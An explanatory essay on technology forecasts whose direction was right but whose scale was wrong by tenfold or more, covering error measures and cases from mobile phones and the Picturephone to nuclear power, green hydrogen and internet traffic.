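# Technology forecasts that get the direction right and the magnitude wrong

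## Direction, magnitude and how errors of scale are measured

Technology forecasting means predicting how a machine, material or technique will develop and spread. It became a structured discipline after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to know which technologies would matter militarily, and private companies took it up more widely in the 1960s and 1970s. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines a forecast broadly, as a prediction of whether or when someone will invent a technology, what it will be like, how well it will perform, or how fast people will adopt it.

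Forecasters have repeatedly seen correctly that a technology would grow but misjudged how much by a factor of ten or more. In 1980, one forecaster expected 900,000 American mobile-phone subscribers by 2000, and the number turned out to be 109 million, according to WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility*. Such errors matter for planning because a phone company that expects a hundred million customers would build a very different network from one that expects a million. The National Research Council committee argued that a forecast succeeds if it leads to better decisions. By that standard, a forecast with the right direction and the wrong scale can be close to worthless.

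The question is whether forecasts tend to underestimate the scale that technologies reach, and if so, for which technologies. The answer matters to anyone planning around advanced AI. It depends a good deal on how the errors are measured, because some common measures make forecasts look too low, or reward forecasters for forecasting low, even when there is no real bias in either direction.

### What a forecast can get wrong

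Suppose that in 2000 an analyst predicted that a million homes would have a cleaning robot by 2010, up from a few thousand. If the robots had vanished from the shops by 2010, the analyst got the direction wrong. If it took until 2014 for a million homes to have one, the timing was wrong. If thirty million homes had one in 2010, the magnitude was wrong. Direction is the easiest of these to get right, so an analyst deserves only a little credit for it. This is partly because there are so few possible answers and partly because people seldom commission forecasts of technologies that nobody expects to grow.

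It also matters which quantity the analyst forecast. Adoption is the number or share of people, households or firms that use a technology. Market size is what buyers spend on it in a year, or how many units they buy. Cost is the price of a unit of whatever the technology delivers, such as a watt of generating capacity. Impact is the effect on something else, such as economic output or the balance of military power.

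A forecast can be right about one measure of a technology and wrong about another. If ten times as many homes buy robots as an analyst expected, at a tenth of the expected price, the revenue forecast is exactly right but the adoption forecast is ten times too low. Forecasters who are too pessimistic about a technology usually put its adoption too low and its cost too high, so a tally of "low" forecasts that included both measures would mix up pessimists and optimists. Impact is the hardest to score, since people can still disagree about the outcome decades later.

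### Forecast ratio and log error

The forecast ratio is the outcome divided by the forecast. If the forecast is one million robots and the outcome is 30 million, the ratio is 30. The ratio is above 1 when the forecast was too low and below 1 when it was too high. The log error is the base-10 logarithm of the forecast ratio, so each unit is a factor of ten. A forecast ten times too low has a log error of 1, and a forecast ten times too high has a log error of −1.

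Ratios suit technologies because technologies grow by multiplication, with each year's sales some multiple of the last year's. A miss of 900,000 users is trivial for a product with a billion users but enormous for one with a million. Errors measured by subtraction are also lopsided, because the number of users cannot fall below zero. A forecast of 10 million users can be too high by at most 10 million, but too low by any amount. The table below compares that forecast with five outcomes.

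| Outcome (users) | Forecast ratio | Log error | Gap in users | Gap as a percentage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01 | −2 | 9.9 million | 9,900% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | −1 | 9 million | 900% |
| 10 million | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 million | 10 | 1 | 90 million | 90% |
| 1 billion | 100 | 2 | 990 million | 99% |

Adding up the gaps in users would suggest that forecasters err overwhelmingly on the low side, because the two underestimates account for nearly all of the total. Percentage errors have the opposite bias, because they understate how far off a low forecast is. A forecast a hundred times too low has an error of only 99%, and *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) points out that predicting zero every time gives an error of just 100%. Only log errors are the same size for forecasts that are too high and too low by the same factor.

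Businesses nonetheless rely heavily on percentage error. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, collected four surveys of forecasting practice, and in the three most recent, between 44% and 52% of respondents used it. Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, showed that choosing between forecasting methods by average percentage error systematically favors methods that predict too low. Tofallis proposes using the logarithm of the ratio of the prediction to the outcome instead, which is the log error with its sign reversed.

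In a simulation by Gneiting, the ranking of three imaginary forecasters depended on how their errors were measured. Each made 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset's value. The "statistician" knew the process that generated the values and forecast its true average, the "optimist" always forecast 5, and the "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The pessimist's average percentage error was about an eighteenth of the statistician's, and the pessimist also did slightly better than the others on absolute error. The optimist did best when Gneiting divided the errors by the forecast instead of the outcome. The statistician, the only one of the three with any skill, did best only on squared error.

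An older fix, which Makridakis proposed in 1993, divides the gap between forecast and outcome by their average. It gives a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate the same score, 164%. But the score levels off near 200%, so a thousandfold miss looks only slightly worse than a tenfold one, and the measure doesn't help with errors that span orders of magnitude.

### How small errors in growth compound

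Suppose a technology has 1,000 users and an analyst expects the number to grow by 20% a year. The analyst would forecast about 38,000 users after 20 years. If the number actually grows by 50% a year, there will be about 3.3 million. The forecast ratio is (1.5/1.2)^20, or about 87, and the log error is 1.94.

The forecast would not have looked absurd after one year, when the analyst expected 1,200 users and there were 1,500. It was about three times too low after five years and nine times too low after ten. On a base-10 log scale, the error grows linearly, by about 0.1 a year. Overestimates compound in the same way. An analyst who expects 50% annual growth and gets 20% is 87 times too high after 20 years.

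Real forecasts contain shocks as well as misjudged trends. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran a backtest on the costs of 53 improving technologies, meaning that they placed themselves at past dates, projected the recent trend forward and compared the projection with what happened. They score each forecast by the difference between the logarithms of the outcome and the forecast, and split that error into two parts:

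error = (true growth rate − estimated growth rate) × years ahead + the sum of the yearly shocks

The shocks partly cancel, so the squared error they cause grows in proportion to the number of years ahead, while the squared error from a misjudged growth rate grows with the square of that number. For most of their tests, Farmer and Lafond estimated the growth rate from five yearly changes in cost. In the simplest version of their model, the two sources then contribute equally to the expected squared error five years ahead, and by twenty years the misjudged growth rate accounts for four-fifths of it. A longer record would make the estimated rate more accurate, but new technologies have only short records.

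Farmer and Lafond also found that the technologies whose costs fell fastest had the largest yearly shocks, which they had no prior reason to expect. So very large errors are to be expected in a fast-moving field, even from unbiased forecasters.

### Converting magnitude into time

An error of magnitude in forecasting a growing quantity is also an error of timing. A quantity that grows 50% a year takes 5.7 years to increase tenfold (log 10 divided by log 1.5). At that rate, a forecast that is ten times too low gives the level the quantity reached 5.7 years before the forecast date, and one that is ten times too high gives the level it will reach 5.7 years after. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 years for a quantity that doubles every year and 47 years for one that grows 5% a year.

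METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) rated AI models by the length of the tasks they could complete half of the time, with length defined as the time a human expert needs. That length had doubled about every seven months over six years. METR noted that because the trend is so steep, measurements that were wrong by a factor of ten would change the predicted arrival date of a given ability by only about two years. This is reassuring for someone who wants to know when an ability will arrive, but much less so for someone who has to plan for a fixed date, because a forecast that is two years off on timing is wrong about task length by a factor of ten.

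The conversion needs a growth rate, and the forecast rate may differ from the real one. In the 87-fold example, the real number of users passed the analyst's 38,000 after nine years, eleven years ahead of schedule. The analyst's own curve would not have reached 3.3 million until more than 24 years after the forecast date. The real growth rate is better where it is known, because it gives the date when the number of users actually reached the forecast level.

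The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores the numerical forecasts in the project's own scenario of AI development solely by speed. Its "pace of progress" multiplier is 1 when events are on schedule and 0.5 when they are moving half as fast. This makes it easy to compare forecasts in different units, but the method assumes that events are following the predicted path and differ from the forecast only in speed.

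A forecast that proves too high is often not just early. Technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped diffusion curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a ceiling. If an analyst expected robots in 100 million homes and the ceiling is 10 million, the forecast is ten times too high, and waiting will not correct it. But in the early years, curves headed for 10 million and 100 million can look almost identical, so a forecaster whose technology has fallen short can nearly always claim that it is late, and for a long time nobody can show otherwise.

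### Median and mean forecasts

A single-number forecast can be the mean of the possible outcomes, the median or something else. Gneiting complains that people ask forecasters for a prediction without specifying which they want, and then grade the answers by whatever measure is available. The choice hardly matters for tomorrow's temperature, but it matters a great deal for a market that may compound for twenty years. If a forecaster thinks a market is equally likely to reach $1 billion, $10 billion or $100 billion, the median is $10 billion and the mean is $37 billion, and either would be an honest forecast.

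The gap between the mean and the median widens quickly with uncertainty. If a forecaster's beliefs follow a bell curve on the log scale with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the mean is 14 times the median, and the outcome will fall below the mean about seven times in eight. A forecaster who reports means will therefore seem habitually optimistic to anyone who counts how often the forecasts were too high. Median forecasts will be too high as often as too low, but across many markets the outcomes will add up to far more than the forecasts did.

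Farmer and Lafond forecast the median because the mean requires also estimating the technology's volatility, and because uncertainty about the growth rate drives the mean towards infinity as the forecast horizon lengthens. Delphi panels, in which experts answer several rounds of anonymous questionnaires, also report a median, but it is the median of the experts' answers, not of any one expert's beliefs. An investor with stakes in many technologies should care about the mean, since one enormous success can pay for all the failures.

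Averaging the forecast ratios of past forecasts can also mislead. If one forecast is ten times too low and another is ten times too high, their ratios are 10 and 0.1. These average to about 5, which wrongly implies that the forecasts were five times too low overall. The log errors average to zero because the two errors are equal in size and opposite in direction.

### Bias and scatter

Bias is the tendency of errors to fall in one direction across many forecasts, and scatter is how widely the errors spread. In slides on forecast measurement hosted by Lancaster University, Kourentzes defines bias as how much forecasters over- or under-forecast on average, and accuracy as how big the errors are regardless of direction. Kourentzes also notes that a forecaster who does well on one may not do well on the other. Suppose one team has log errors of 1, −1, 1 and −1, and another has an error of 0.3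 every time. The first team has no bias, but each of its forecasts is out by a factor of ten. The second team's forecasts are always too low by a factor of two. Its clients can correct for this by doubling them, but no single multiplier would correct the first team's forecasts, because they miss in both directions.

It makes sense to report bias and accuracy separately. *Alternatives to accuracy and bias metrics based on percentage errors*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory report on models of the Earth's radiation belts, recommends the median of the log ratios as the measure of bias and a second, symmetric measure for accuracy. A single very large error also has little effect on the median.

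A bias is hard to detect when forecast errors vary widely. If log errors have a standard deviation of 1, the average of twenty forecasts has a standard error of about 0.22, so a true bias of 0.3, a factor of two, could easily be mistaken for chance. It would take about 44 independent forecasts for that bias to be two standard errors from zero. Forty forecasts of the same technology from the same decade are not independent, because they will all be too low if the technology takes off. The claim that forecasts tend to underestimate scale is therefore about the typical log error across many separate technologies, and a handful of famous misses cannot establish it. It may hold for consumer gadgets but not for power stations.

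## Computers, copiers and mobile phones, whose markets were forecast far too low

The forecast of 900,000 American mobile-phone subscribers by 2000 is probably the best-known underestimate in technology forecasting. Phone companies, equipment makers and consultants forecast the mobile market from the late 1970s onward, and enough of their forecasts survive to show how the errors changed as the market grew. Most of these forecasts were too low, but few by nearly as much. The stories about computers and copiers are nearly as famous, but there is less evidence for them, and some of the best stories are false.

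### The forecast of 900,000 subscribers

With 109 million subscribers in 2000, the forecast ratio is 121 and the log error is 2.08. The subscriber count is consistent with the Los Angeles Times' *An evolution from talk to text*, in which the telecoms analyst Roger Entner said that 40% of consumers had cellphones by 2000, or about 113 million people if that share held for the whole population. Commercial service began in October 1983, and the trade paper RCR Wireless reported that it had a million subscribers less than four years later. The market therefore reached the forecast level about 13 years early and grew by an average of 43% a year from then until 2000.

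It is much less clear who made the forecast. The earliest dated account, the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Will Buy McCaw Cellular for $12.6 Billion* (August 1993), mentions a study from the early 1980s by an unnamed consultant. Sheth and Sisodia, two business professors writing in the mid-1990s, credited the forecast to Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm. WatersTechnology names McKinsey, a consultancy it says was working for AT&T in 1980. *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* (2024), from the newsletter So What?, also names McKinsey but gives 900,000 as a forecast for the whole world. Craig McCaw, whose company AT&T agreed to buy in 1993, reportedly came across the figure in an AT&T document in 1981.

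Most of these accounts would be consistent if McKinsey wrote the study, AT&T paid for it and other people later took the number to be AT&T's own. That is a guess that only the study itself could confirm. We can be reasonably sure that a forecast of 900,000 American subscribers was circulating at AT&T in the early 1980s. McKinsey's authorship is plausible, but only the later accounts mention it. The worldwide version looks like a garbled retelling, since the two accounts from the 1990s both give the number as a forecast for the United States. Using the worldwide version would also make the error much bigger, with the actual number of subscribers more than 500 times the forecast.

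The history in Davis's *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services* makes it hard to believe that the forecast simply caused AT&T to abandon mobile phones, as is usually claimed. AT&T had asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which allocates radio frequencies, for mobile spectrum several times before 1968, and it submitted a design for a cellular system in 1971. In 1979 it told Congress that it would build systems covering 70 cities within five years of getting permission, and its new cellular subsidiary received the first licenses in the early 1980s. AT&T lost the business in 1984, when the settlement of a government antitrust case broke up the company and gave cellular service to the regional phone companies.

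Davis had help from two people who had worked on AT&T's cellular projects, so the history may be biased in the company's favor. AT&T lobbied for cellular for more than a decade, so it is unlikely to have expected nothing from the technology. The forecast may still have made the company less inclined to fight for cellular in the break-up, though the Los Angeles Times story says only that the study "apparently" persuaded executives to play the technology down.

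McCaw benefited more than AT&T did from AT&T's forecast of 900,000 cellular subscribers nationwide. In the early 1980s a cellular license cost about $4.50 for each resident of the area it covered, a price low enough to make licenses worth buying even on that estimate. McCaw bought as many as possible and used AT&T's projections to help secure loans for more. By August 1993 the company had more than 2 million subscribers, over twice the number AT&T had forecast for the entire country.

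### Other forecasts of the American market

The forecast of 900,000 was well below what most people in the industry expected. In January 1979, AT&T began a market trial in Chicago that served 2,000 customers, to find out which kinds of business would buy mobile phones and how much the price would matter. According to Davis, the trial led to the estimate that 2% of the population would eventually subscribe, which was the conventional view when companies first applied for licenses in 1982.

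The conventional estimate of 2% would have been 4.6 million people at the time, about five times the famous forecast. By 2000 about 39% of Americans subscribed, so the estimate was roughly 19 times too low. That is still a terrible forecast, but the error is only about a sixth as large as the one usually quoted. Because the 2% had no date attached, the error was in the ceiling of the diffusion curve, the share of people who would ever subscribe.

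Forecasters in this period had very little evidence of demand for mobile telephones. The phones had existed since 1946, but they shared so few radio channels that a customer in New York could wait many years for one, so sales reflected the supply of channels rather than demand. The cellular design removed most of this constraint by dividing a city into small cells and reusing the same channels in many of them. Davis says this promised a thousandfold increase in capacity.

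They were also mostly thinking about car phones. Motorola, AT&T's main rival in cellular equipment, demonstrated a hand-held phone in 1973, and the press was very excited. But Invention & Technology's *Hold The Phone* describes the demonstration as basically a stunt to get attention in the fight over spectrum. It says nobody at Motorola, AT&T or the FCC expected many consumers to pay for a phone they carried around. A forecast of how many drivers would pay for a car phone might have been quite reasonable and still useless for predicting the mobile market in 2000.

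Forecasts became much more accurate, at least over short periods, once people could buy the service. In Chicago, the first city to get it, operators expected 7,000 to 10,000 subscribers in the first year, and Gregson, in *Cellular licenses*, reports that 4,000 to 5,000 customers had placed orders within a week. Davis reports a survey of 27 early systems, which on average had 14% more subscribers after six months than their operators had forecast. The three largest markets were 20% ahead, but the markets ranked 11th to 20th were slightly behind, with 1,648 subscribers against a forecast of 1,699.

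The survey led many analysts to raise their five-year projections. Forecasts from around 1987 ranged from no growth, with subscribers staying at 1.5% of the population in most markets, to 4% or more within five years. In August 1993 an estimated 12 million people subscribed, nearly 5% of the population. The higher forecasts were therefore about right, though the forecasters had no better idea than anyone else of what would happen by 2000.

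Journalists had stopped expecting a figure near 900,000 long before then. *When cell phones were a "hot new industry"* (Yuan and Pressman, 2020) revisits Colin Leinster's 1984 Fortune article about a coming "cellular explosion". A phone cost $2,500 at the time, and Leinster worried, among other things, that prices wouldn't fall fast enough. Yet the article, as copied on the phone forum Esato, includes a prediction of nearly a million subscribers by 1990 in just the eight metropolitan areas that already had service, even if the cost of subscribing never fell.

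Leinster also cited estimates that cellular would be a $12-billion-a-year industry within ten years, with $4 billion coming from calls. In the mid-1990s Sheth and Sisodia put the number of American subscribers at 20 million and the average revenue from each at about $70 a month, which comes to nearly $17 billion a year. The estimate for calls was therefore too low by a factor of about four.

The same figures show that the size of the error depends on whether it is measured in subscribers or revenue. At the 1985 average of $197 a month, the 900,000 subscribers forecast for 2000 would have paid operators $2.1 billion a year. By the mid-1990s there were 22 times as many subscribers as forecast, but they brought in only about eight times as much money because the price had fallen.

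### Forecasts from the 1990s

By the early 1990s forecasters had a decade of sales to work with. *Forecasting the mobile communications market* (Kelly, 1996) compares trade-press predictions from 1991 and 1992 with what happened afterwards. Kelly headed operations analysis at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. GSM, in the first row of the table, was the new European standard for digital phones.

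| Forecast made in 1991 or 1992 | Forecaster | What had happened by 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million GSM subscribers in Europe by 1995 | BIS Strategic Decisions | More than 7 million by the middle of the year |
| 11.5 million cellular subscribers in Europe by 2000 | EMCI | More than 19 million by the middle of the year |
| 16 million cellular subscribers in Europe by 2000 | ETCO | As above |
| 20 million cellular subscribers in Europe by 2000 | PA Consulting | As above |
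| 100 million cellular subscribers worldwide by 2000 | Motorola | Probably more than 75 million by the end of the year |
| 15% annual growth | Economic Services | 48.8% annual growth worldwide since 1991 |

By 1995, actual figures had already passed two of the three forecasts for Europe in 2000 and were about to pass the third. The GSM forecast was at least 3.7 times too low within four years. The error in the growth forecast, which may look like the mildest in the table, compounds to a similar size. A market that grows by 15% a year is 1.7 times as large after four years, while one that grows by 48.8% is 4.9 times as large.

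Kelly found that suppliers, operators and consultants had "consistently underestimated" the market for a decade. As a result, companies planned too little network capacity and ran short of handsets, and regulators misjudged how much spectrum the industry would need. But demand exceeded the operators' business plans by so much that they easily met most of their targets. Beating a low forecast makes an operator look well run, so this success probably didn't encourage anyone to raise the forecasts.

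Kelly then listed the forecasts for 2000 that were current in 1995, when anyone who followed the industry could see that the previous set had been too low. In 1999 the ITU expected more than half a billion mobile users by the end of the decade. The last column below uses 500 million as the outcome, so the ratios are minimums.

| Forecaster | Forecast for 2000, worldwide | Annual growth this implied | Forecast ratio, at least |
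|---|---|---|---|
| Motorola | 200 million | 24.0% | 2.5 |
| MTA-EMCI | 246 million | 28.3% | 2.0 |
| ITU | 260 million | 29.5% | 1.9 |
| AT&T | 300 million | 32.7% | 1.7 |
| Ericsson | 350 million | 36.1% | 1.4 |

All five forecasts were too low again, though the MTA-EMCI ratio is a little unfair because its figure left out some of the newer digital services. Motorola had doubled its earlier forecast and still had the lowest number on the list. Ericsson, which also made network equipment and phones, had the highest. So it's hard to explain the errors by commercial interests, since two companies in much the same business were at opposite ends of the range.

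The forecasters all assumed that growth was about to slow sharply. The market had been growing by nearly 49% a year, and even Ericsson's forecast implied only 36%. Starting from the 75 million users at the end of 1995 and assuming five more years of growth at the recent rate would have produced a forecast of about 550 million, which would have been more accurate than any in the table, including the one from the agency that collected the data.

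Forecasters had some reason to assume a slowdown. Most consumer products follow an S-shaped curve, and the growth rate of mobile subscriptions had been falling, so a curve fitted to the data in 1992 would have shown a market beginning to mature. In early 1993 the growth rate began to rise again. Kelly called this the "double peak", and blamed it for making forecasts as little as two years old "hopelessly out of date". The second peak appeared in nearly every country but had different local causes. In New Zealand it came with the switch from analogue to digital phones, in Hong Kong with the end of a capacity shortage, in the Philippines with new competitors and lower prices, and in Japan with a move from business customers to households.

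The conventional American estimate of 1982 was too low by a factor of about 19, and the global forecasts of 1995 by perhaps a factor of two. Part of the improvement came from looking five years ahead instead of eighteen. In base-10 logarithms, the error per year of forecast was about 0.07 for the 1982 estimate and 0.06 for the 1995 forecasts, so on that measure the industry's forecasting had improved very little.

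Some of the industry's later forecasts were too high, including several prominent forecasts of American mobile traffic used to estimate spectrum needs. Multiplying every mobile forecast by two or three would have worked well in 1995, but nobody could have known in advance when that correction would stop working.

### Early computers and the Xerox 914

IBM announced the 701, its first production computer for scientific work, in 1952. Before building it, the company took a paper plan to about 20 organizations that might rent one for at least $12,000 a month. Thomas Watson Jr., IBM's president, told stockholders in April 1953 that the company had expected five orders from the trip and received 18. Orders were 3.6 times the forecast, even though IBM had direct access to the customers.

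The error was modest, though, and concerned one sales trip for one very expensive machine. IBM eventually shipped 19, so the 18 orders were a nearly perfect guide to the market for the 701, but not to the market for computers in general, which would depend on far cheaper machines with other uses.

Watson's remarks are also the likely source of a much more famous forecast. People often quote his father, Thomas Watson Sr., as saying in 1943 that there was a world market for maybe five computers. IBM says the line comes from a misunderstanding of what the younger Watson told the stockholders. If so, people mistook the five orders IBM had expected from 20 potential customers for a limit on world demand, and left out that IBM had sold more than three times as many.

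Bill Gates is often quoted as saying in 1981 that 640 kilobytes of memory ought to be enough for anybody, but he denies it, and nobody has produced a source from the time. Even if he said it, the remark is also poor evidence of a low market forecast, because it concerns how much memory a program needs and not the size of a market.

Ken Olsen, who founded the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, said in 1977 that there was no reason for anyone to have a computer in the home. He later explained that he meant a central computer that would control things like the heating and lights, not a personal computer. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, an essay on why such predictions fail, repeats the remark without that context as an example of how people underestimated computers. The misreading may have lasted because Olsen's company was slow to take personal computers seriously.

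Insiders did misjudge the photocopier, but it is hard to quantify how badly. Chester Carlson invented xerography, the process behind the modern photocopier, in 1938 and spent years offering it to office-equipment companies, including IBM, which reportedly turned it down. A small company called Haloid, which later became Xerox, took it up and in 1959 introduced the 914, the first successful copier to use ordinary paper. IBM had also looked at the 914, and its consultants, Arthur D. Little, advised that the machine had no future in the office. IBM did not start selling its own copiers until 1970, and it gave up in 1988.

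Of these two failures, only AT&T's was an error of scale. Its forecasters correctly expected cellular subscriptions to grow, but their forecast was a hundred times too low. The consultants who saw "no future" got the direction wrong, at least for offices, and IBM based its decision on their forecast.

The people who tell these stories don't always think they are typical. Sheth and Sisodia introduced the 900,000 forecast as a "rare instance" of wild underestimation. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* lists wireless phones, computers, cars and railroads among the technologies whose spread surprised people, sometimes even their inventors, but accepts that forecasts in general are far too optimistic.

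### The dispute over Uber's market

Forecasters can also get the scale wrong by measuring the wrong market, even if they measure it carefully. In June 2014 investors valued Uber, the ride-hailing company, at $17 billion. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, published an estimate of $5.9 billion. He started with global spending on taxis and car services, about $100 billion a year. He assumed that this market would grow by 6% annually, and that Uber would eventually win 10% of it and keep 20% of each fare.

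Bill Gurley replied the following month. He sat on Uber's board and was a partner at Benchmark, a venture capital firm that had invested early in the company. He objected that Damodaran had treated the existing taxi business as the limit of Uber's market. If Uber's rides were cheaper and easier to get than taxis, he argued, people would use them for trips they would never have taken by taxi. Some would also drive their own cars less or stop owning one, so the estimate should include part of the world's spending on private cars. Gurley put the potential market at $450 billion to $1.3 trillion a year.

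Damodaran's assumptions imply that customers would spend about $18 billion a year on Uber rides after ten years. In 2024 they spent about $83 billion, so the forecast ratio is 4.6. Uber's total bookings that year were $163 billion because it had also built a large food-delivery business, which was not part of the taxi market. If all bookings count, the ratio is about nine.

Damodaran's 6% growth rate was a reasonable assumption about taxis. To reach $83 billion with the same 10% share, he would have had to assume that the taxi market would grow by more than 23% a year for a decade, which no record of taxi fares could have justified. Data on what people did when rides became cheaper and easier to find would have helped, but in 2014 it was available only from the few cities where Uber was already well established.

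The outcome does not prove that Gurley was right about the size of the market. Uber's rides in 2024 came to less than a fifth of his lower estimate. Other ride-hailing companies account for some of the difference, but the top of his range depended on a great many people giving up their cars, and private car ownership has not collapsed. Damodaran defined the market too narrowly, but Gurley's definition may yet prove too broad, and a forecaster who counts everything a new product might replace can justify almost any market size.

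## Nuclear power, internet traffic and driverless cars, which were forecast far too high

AT&T's forecast of 900,000 mobile subscribers was about a hundred times too low. Ten years earlier, in 1970, the company had made a worse error in the other direction when it predicted that a million video telephones would be in use by 1980. Almost nobody bought one. Government agencies, equipment makers, consultants and chief executives have all overestimated technologies on this scale. They were usually right that the technology would grow, but it reached a tenth or less of the size they expected.

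### The Picturephone

AT&T showed its Picturephone at the New York World's Fair in 1964 and opened public booths in three cities that year, where a three-minute call cost $16 to $27. In 1970 it launched an improved model for offices and homes, starting in Pittsburgh. According to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, company officials predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975 and a million by 1980. Digital Trends reports a lower target for 1975, 50,000 sets in 25 cities, but the same million for 1980. NYU Poly Archives' *The Picturephone Mod II* quotes AT&T as saying the service "may be a billion dollar business" by 1980.

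Gizmodo reports 100 subscribers in 1973, each paying about $169 a month. Museum of the Fallen, an anonymous website and a weaker source, gives a peak of 453 users that year and reports only five sets still in service by July 1974. Both counts could be right if some subscribers were companies with several sets. Even by the higher count, the lower forecast for 1975 was more than 100 times the service's peak number of users.

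AT&T spent an estimated $500 million developing the Picturephone but had effectively stopped marketing it by 1976, according to *Our love affair with the videophone*. The ratio of outcome to forecast for 1980 is therefore close to zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. An average of log errors has to leave such a case out, which makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were, but a median can include it.

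In 2004, the business researchers Schnaars and Wymbs blamed the Picturephone's failure on its cost and a weak economy, among other things. They also found that nobody wanted a videophone because nobody else had one. Mobile phones didn't have this problem because they could call every existing telephone from the day they were bought. The Picturephone was also hard to make cheaper, since each line needed an amplifier every mile and three pairs of wires instead of one.

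### Nuclear power

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects civil nuclear power, made its forecast of the industry's size in 2000 while the industry was growing very fast. World nuclear capacity rose from 7 gigawatts (GW) in 1965 to 20 GW in 1970 and about 92 GW in 1975. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large reactor. Goodman and Krymm's *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000* gave the agency's most likely figure for 2000 as 3,600 GW and its maximum as 5,300 GW.

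The actual figure was just under 352 GW, so the forecast ratio for the most likely case is 0.098 and the log error is −1.01. Critics of the industry have quoted the forecast as 4,450 GW, which is the midpoint of the agency's two figures and makes the error look somewhat larger. The US Atomic Energy Commission expected between 850 and 1,400 GW in the United States alone, but the country ended the century with 98 GW.

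The IAEA expected growth in nuclear power to slow sharply, so simple extrapolation doesn't explain why its forecast was ten times too high. World capacity had grown by 29% a year over the previous decade, and reaching 3,600 GW required only 16% a year. The actual rate was 5.5%. Forecasters in 1995 also expected growth in mobile phones to slow, but their forecasts were too low, so allowing for a slowdown doesn't help much without some idea of how large it will be.

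The economic case for nuclear power looked very strong. The price of oil had just quadrupled, and Goodman and Krymm calculated that nuclear fuel would cost at most a quarter as much as oil per unit of electricity. They thought that, on cost alone, nearly every large power station built after 1980 to run around the clock should be nuclear.

They also foresaw most of the obstacles, including financing, licensing, safety and public acceptance. Their maximum of 5,300 GW assumed that all the constraints specific to nuclear power would disappear within ten years. Their most likely figure allowed for those constraints but was still about two-thirds of the maximum, while actual capacity was one-fifteenth of it.

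Part of that shortfall came from weak overall demand for electricity. Koomey and Nate Hultman show in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* that American electricity use grew by about 7% a year from 1960 until the early 1970s, but by only about 3% after the oil shocks. Over 25 years, that difference compounds to a factor of 2.6. If the Atomic Energy Commission was counting on 7%, slower demand accounts for roughly 40% of its log error. Higher oil prices made nuclear power look more attractive, but they also helped reduce the need for it by slowing the growth in electricity demand.

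The rest of the error came from nuclear power's share of the market, which was much smaller than forecasters expected. Builders started many reactors with as little as 10% of the design complete, costs rose instead of falling, and interest rates reached about 20%. Utilities eventually cancelled every American reactor ordered after 1973. Koomey and Hultman found that 40% of all American reactor cancellations came before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which many people blame for the shortfall. Costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident.

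Like many other energy forecasters, nuclear forecasters expected too much demand. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us*, found that American energy use in 2000 was at the very bottom of the range that dozens of forecasters had projected in the 1970s. But some nuclear forecasts were also meant to promote the technology. Craig and colleagues describe a 1962 forecast by the Atomic Energy Commission as "designed to sell nuclear power plants".

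The forecasts came down slowly. In 1980 the IAEA Bulletin gave a range of 1,030 to 1,650 GW for 2000, which was three to five times too high. The agency produced new projections in 1982, 1984, 1986 and 1987, and the IAEA Bulletin (1989) said that forecasting had become "a most difficult task". In 1992 a group of the industry's critics, including Greenpeace, forecast at most 360 GW, which was almost exactly right. Their forecast was much easier to make, though, because reactors take so long to build that most of those due by 2000 were already running or under construction.

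Some later forecasts were too low. The International Energy Agency expected 323 GW of nuclear capacity in 2020, according to the World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power*. The world had 377 GW at the end of 2024.

### Green hydrogen

Companies make green hydrogen by splitting water with renewable electricity, in machines called electrolysers. Many governments want it for steelmaking, shipping and other industries that are hard to run on electricity directly. Odenweller and Ueckerdt, in *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, followed 190 projects that developers had announced for 2023. In 2021, developers planned to add 4.3 GW of capacity in 2023. The planned total fell to 2.6 GW in 2022 and 1 GW in 2023. Developers finished 0.3 GW on time, or 7% of the original total, a log error of −1.2.

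Even the 7% overstates how accurate the original announcements were. Of the capacity on the 2021 list, 86% was late, 14% had disappeared and almost none was finished on schedule, so most of the 0.3 GW must have come from projects that developers added later. None of the projects on the 2021 and 2022 lists that lacked a final investment decision were finished on time.

Nuclear forecasts were wrong by a factor of ten over 25 years, and hydrogen developers were wrong by the same factor over only two. Part of the reason is that developers announced plants they had not yet committed to build. Odenweller and Ueckerdt note that the pandemic, the European energy crisis and rising interest rates may have made 2022 and 2023 unusually bad years, but they also found that electrolysers had become more expensive and that few buyers had agreed to take the hydrogen. PIK's *Green hydrogen* (2025), a summary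 from the institute where both work, gives the main reason as high cost and little willingness to pay.

Despite the shortfall, the capacity that developers had announced for 2030 rose from 161 GW in 2021 to 422 GW in 2023, 97% of which was still at the concept or feasibility stage. Odenweller and Ueckerdt estimate that building all of it would take $1.3 trillion in subsidies without a carbon price.

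### Internet traffic

In the late 1990s many people in the telecoms industry believed that internet traffic was doubling about every 100 days. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the FCC, wrote that it had doubled every 90 days in 1999. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T Labs, checked the claim against the available data and found in *Internet growth* that traffic was doubling about once a year.

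A quantity that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.5-fold in a year and nearly 2,000-fold in three years. One that doubles every year grows only eightfold in three years, which is smaller by a factor of about 250, a log error of −2.4. Odlyzko estimated that traffic on American internet backbones, the main long-distance links, was 2,500 to 4,000 terabytes a month in December 1997 and 20,000 to 35,000 three years later. If traffic had doubled every 100 days, as was popularly claimed, the later figure would have been at least 5 million.

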